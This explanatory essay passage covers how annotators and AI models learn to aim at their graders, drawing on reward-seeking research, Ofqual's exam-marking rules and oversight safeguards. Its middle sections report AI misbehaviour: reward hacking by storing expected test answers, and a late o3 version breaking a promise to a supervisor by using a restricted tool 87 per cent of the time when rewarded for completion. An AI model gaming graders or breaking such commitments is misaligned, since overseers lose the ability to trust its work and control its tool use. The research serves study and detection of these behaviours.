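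A similar preference could affect AI reviewers of research. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated peer review with language models and found cases where the reviewers scored an AI-written paper well above a matched human one. Thirteen people with graduate-level or higher training in computer science then reviewed the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, without being told who had written each paper. Because these were the most extreme cases, this check can help show whether the favouritism was justified in them, but not how common it is.

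The table sets out how far this evidence supports each step.

| Step | Best evidence | What that evidence does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores annotators | Car-advert project scored 44 accounts | How common the practice is |
| Pay or further work depends on the score | Same project discarded two accounts' labels | Pay, dismissal or repeated scoring |
| Judgements drift towards the AI | Annotators adopted AI suggestions | People who see only grades |
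| Developers train or test models on the labels | Car-advert project did both | Labels from people who had adapted to a grader |
| Agreement rises as checking gets worse | AI-influenced labels raised models' scores | Whether people missed more of the AI's mistakes |

Each link in the chain is plausible, and some are routine, but none of these studies followed the whole chain. A company that employs annotators could test the uncertain part fairly easily by randomly assigning some to receive AI scores and others to receive expert feedback. After a month, it could give everyone the same new items without any scoring. If the AI-graded group missed more of the AI's mistakes, it would have learned the grader.

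### AI models that aim at their graders

Developers have a similar problem with the models themselves. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models learn *reward-seeking*, which means pursuing what the grader rewards instead of what their developers or users want.

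Reward-seeking differs from *reward hacking*, AI researchers' term for exploiting a flaw in the grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could make its program pass by storing the expected test answers. The model reasons that a grader would probably catch the trick, so it solves the problem properly. It is seeking reward without hacking or, in the terms used for human learners, aiming at the grader without gaming it, like a student who writes a careful essay only because padding might lose marks.

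Such a model behaves just like one that wants to do the task well, as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that its grader rewarded a certain feature, while another party, such as the user, wanted the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy's work showed the feature:

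grader gap = rate when the grader wants it and the other party does not − rate when the other party wants it and the grader does not

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The comparison needs two copies because a single set of documents might make a feature more salient to the model, or lead it to infer that users also want it.

In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not complete its task without it. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

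| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), adds that this version's rate was close to 87 per cent before it had read any of the documents, so the documents about a grader that rewarded honesty account for most of the gap. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training across 14 coding evaluations, though more clearly in some than in others.

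The method seems to detect reward-seeking. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that outside researchers had trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86 points on one coding feature, against 33 for the ordinary version. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, so more training against a grader evidently does not always produce more reward-seeking. The difference may lie in the models, their training or the details of the replication.

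Researchers have run similar tests on people. The job applicants who described themselves as more analytical for an AI assessor were also responding to a belief about who would judge them. Researchers cannot copy a person, so they have to compare randomly assigned groups or the same people on two occasions.

The comparison between models and annotators has limits. Training changes a model's internal numbers to favour whatever scored well, and a model can go through far more graded attempts than an annotator can. People also have motives that the grader did not give them, such as pride in their work or dislike of a customer's product, and they can get tired or bored. A result about o3 therefore doesn't show that annotators have the same problem, but it is a reason to test them for it.

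### Why varied training can have opposite effects

Varied practice helped pilots cope with a surprise failure, but more varied training may encourage reward-seeking in AI models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

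An earlier toy model, described in the online post *Physics of RL*, makes the reasoning easier to follow. A model sometimes reasons about what the grader wants and sometimes just uses skills specific to the task. Its expected reward is:

expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

Here p is the probability that it reasons about the grader, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it does not. If s is larger than l, training increases p. But l also rises as task-specific skill improves with practice, so l may reach s before p has grown much.

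Suppose a developer can run 1,000 training attempts. With ten tasks, the model gets 100 attempts at each. With 500 tasks, it gets only two at each, so its task-specific skills hardly improve. If what the model learns about the grader on one task helps on the next, its reasoning about the grader can benefit from all 1,000 attempts in both cases, so more varied training favors reward-seeking. In the post's simulations, the rarer this reasoning was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to become dominant.

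The result depends on skills that transfer badly. A reader commented on the post that arithmetic probably generalises well too, and that arithmetic is not reward-seeking. The pilots learned how thrust and airspeed affect control, and this also transferred because it helps with many kinds of failure. They had no automatic grader to study during practice, so an understanding of the aircraft was the most useful thing the runs had in common.

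Both results therefore fit the explanation that varied practice favours whatever helps on all the tasks, whether that is a general skill or knowledge of the grader. An annotator who moves between medical, legal and travel questions while the same AI scores everything gets plenty of practice at predicting that AI's scores. If specialists in each field give the feedback, learning to predict one of them helps less on the next project, while careful reading helps in all three fields. Companies that want the benefit of variety should vary the graders as well as the tasks. This follows from the model, but nobody in these studies tried it with annotators.

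### England's rules on exam marking

Ofqual, England's exams regulator, does not allow AI to be the sole means of deciding a student's mark. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper that Ofqual published in January, restates this rule. The rule exists because Ofqual's regulations require human judgement and because AI carries risks of bias, inaccuracy and poor transparency.

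Ofqual set out this rule in its wider AI policy (Ofqual, 2024), which it revised in July 2026. Its summary of the revised policy stresses safe innovation and proportionate regulation and does not mention marking.

In the January paper, Williamson accepts that AI marking could be justified in high-stakes exams under the right conditions, but finds that current evidence does not support a general case for it. Each qualification needs evidence about its own students, questions and skills. Ofqual is "particularly supportive" of work on using AI for quality assurance, where people remain the main markers.

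Williamson compares several ways of combining AI and human marking. If an AI marks first and a person reviews every mark, nobody saves any time, and the AI's mark may pull the reviewer's judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. If a person checks only a sample and finds a bad mark, the exam board has to decide whether to have people re-mark everything. To avoid anchoring, the AI and a person can mark the same work separately, with a reviewer looking at large differences.

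Separate marking would probably work well for a single exam, but repeated use could bring back the original problem. Williamson suggests, as one possibility, sending the human marker for further training when the two marks differ enough. If that training teaches markers to avoid disagreeing with the AI, they could learn to predict its mark. Exam boards could reduce that risk by having the reviewer judge the two differing marks without knowing which came from the AI, and retraining the marker only if the reviewer finds the human mark wrong.

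### Independent checks and unscored work

An independent test of annotators compares their labels with those of experts who have not seen the AI's output. This safeguard has the best record, since independent tests exposed inflated scores in American schools and confirmed a small real gain in Brazil. Epoch's hand-graded tasks served the same purpose for AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on them, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

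The main cost is expert time. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes expert review as a common form of quality control but notes that experts are rarer and more expensive than other workers. Projects often save money by sending experts only the items on which people disagree. That fails here because annotators who follow the grader repeat its mistakes, so those items show no disagreement.

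Experts should instead check some items on which the annotators and the AI grader agree. In the invented example, 10 of the 820 agreed answers are wrong at first (about 1 per cent), rising to 55 of 910 (6 per cent) once annotators follow the grader half the time. In a sample of 200 agreed answers, experts would expect about two mistakes before the drift and twelve after it. The random sample in the clinical-trial project could catch these shared mistakes, but a rule that forwards only low-confidence cases would miss them.

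A company can also use models from other developers as a cheap extra check. Ventirozos and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra judge 1,445 of the links their Gemini model had helped to create. Claude rejected 1.5 per cent and GPT 2.3 per cent. Seventeen links were rejected by both, and all 17 were real mistakes. The check did not look for links that Gemini had missed. Models from different companies may also miss the same mistakes, so their approval cannot replace an expert's.

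Tracking outcomes that do not count towards the score takes less work, because annotation software can record them automatically. It could log how long people spend on each item, how often they contradict the AI, and how often experts side with them when they do. The simulator in the surgical study recorded far more than it graded, which is the only reason the researchers discovered that coached students' dominant hands had slowed down. But such records need interpretation, because annotators may contradict the AI less often if they have stopped thinking for themselves or if the AI has improved. If a company paid annotators for disagreeing with the AI, they would probably disagree more, but their judgement would not necessarily improve.

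### Human adjudicators

Human adjudication means that a person makes the final decision in a dispute. Pearson uses it for its English test. The car-advert project used it too, with a person reviewing every affected record so that no annotators lost their work because of the model's output alone.

Adjudicators are useful only if they can disagree with the AI when it is wrong. *Project Kaleidoscope* tries to reduce automation bias by requiring reviewers to choose a label from the full list instead of clicking to approve the suggested one. That removes the easiest way to agree without thinking. But reviewers still see the suggestion, and the project uses their labels to decide which AI judges are accurate enough to use. If the suggestions influenced the reviewers, AI judges that make mistakes similar to those in the suggestions would look more accurate than they are. Having reviewers label some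 items before seeing a suggestion would show how large this effect is.

People also disagree with each other when no AI is involved. The reviewers for *LLM-REVal*, who didn't know who had written each paper, agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.52. A single adjudicator may therefore overrule an annotator who was right. Using two or three adjudicators is more reliable but costs proportionately more.

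People may need to keep doing ordinary work to become good adjudicators. Williamson lists the loss of assessment expertise among the risks of AI marking, because fewer people would get practice at marking. An exam board could save money for years by giving routine scripts to software, then find that few people have enough experience to tell when the software is wrong. Keeping some routine work for people is a way to prevent this, though it gives up part of the savings.

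### Planted test cases

A planted test case is an item with a known answer that a manager mixes into ordinary work. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* describes comparison with known answers as one of the simplest and most powerful ways to measure annotation quality. This comparison does not require an AI grader's opinion if experts supplied the answers.

Airports test security screeners in a similar way. In *threat image projection*, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The software grades a human monitor and gives the screener practice at spotting threats that almost never appear in real luggage.

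A higher detection rate could mean that screeners have become better at recognising weapons, or that they have come to know the pictures. To find out which, an airport would need to test them with pictures they had never seen, and ideally with real objects hidden in bags. If they did well on the old pictures but badly on the new test, they would have learned to recognise those particular pictures rather than weapons in general.

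Companies could test the people who oversee AI agents in the same way, by mixing invented records of harmful actions into the records they review. The effect on real oversight would need testing. Projected images resemble the weapons that screeners look for, but a new AI system's failures may look nothing like the ones its developers thought to plant.

When a company plants cases to test its annotators, the choice of cases matters more than their number. In the invented example, people who followed the grader on half of the answers were still 90 per cent accurate overall. They would pass a test made up only of easy cases that the AI gets right. But if the company planted 40 cases that the AI gets wrong, an independent annotator would catch about 36, while one who followed the grader half the time would catch about 18, a difference too large to be chance.

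Such cases are expensive because experts have to find the AI's mistakes and agree on the right answers. If one item in every 50 were a planted case, an annotator would also have to label 2,000 items to see all 40. The company would need new cases whenever it updated the grader, since the new version would make different mistakes.
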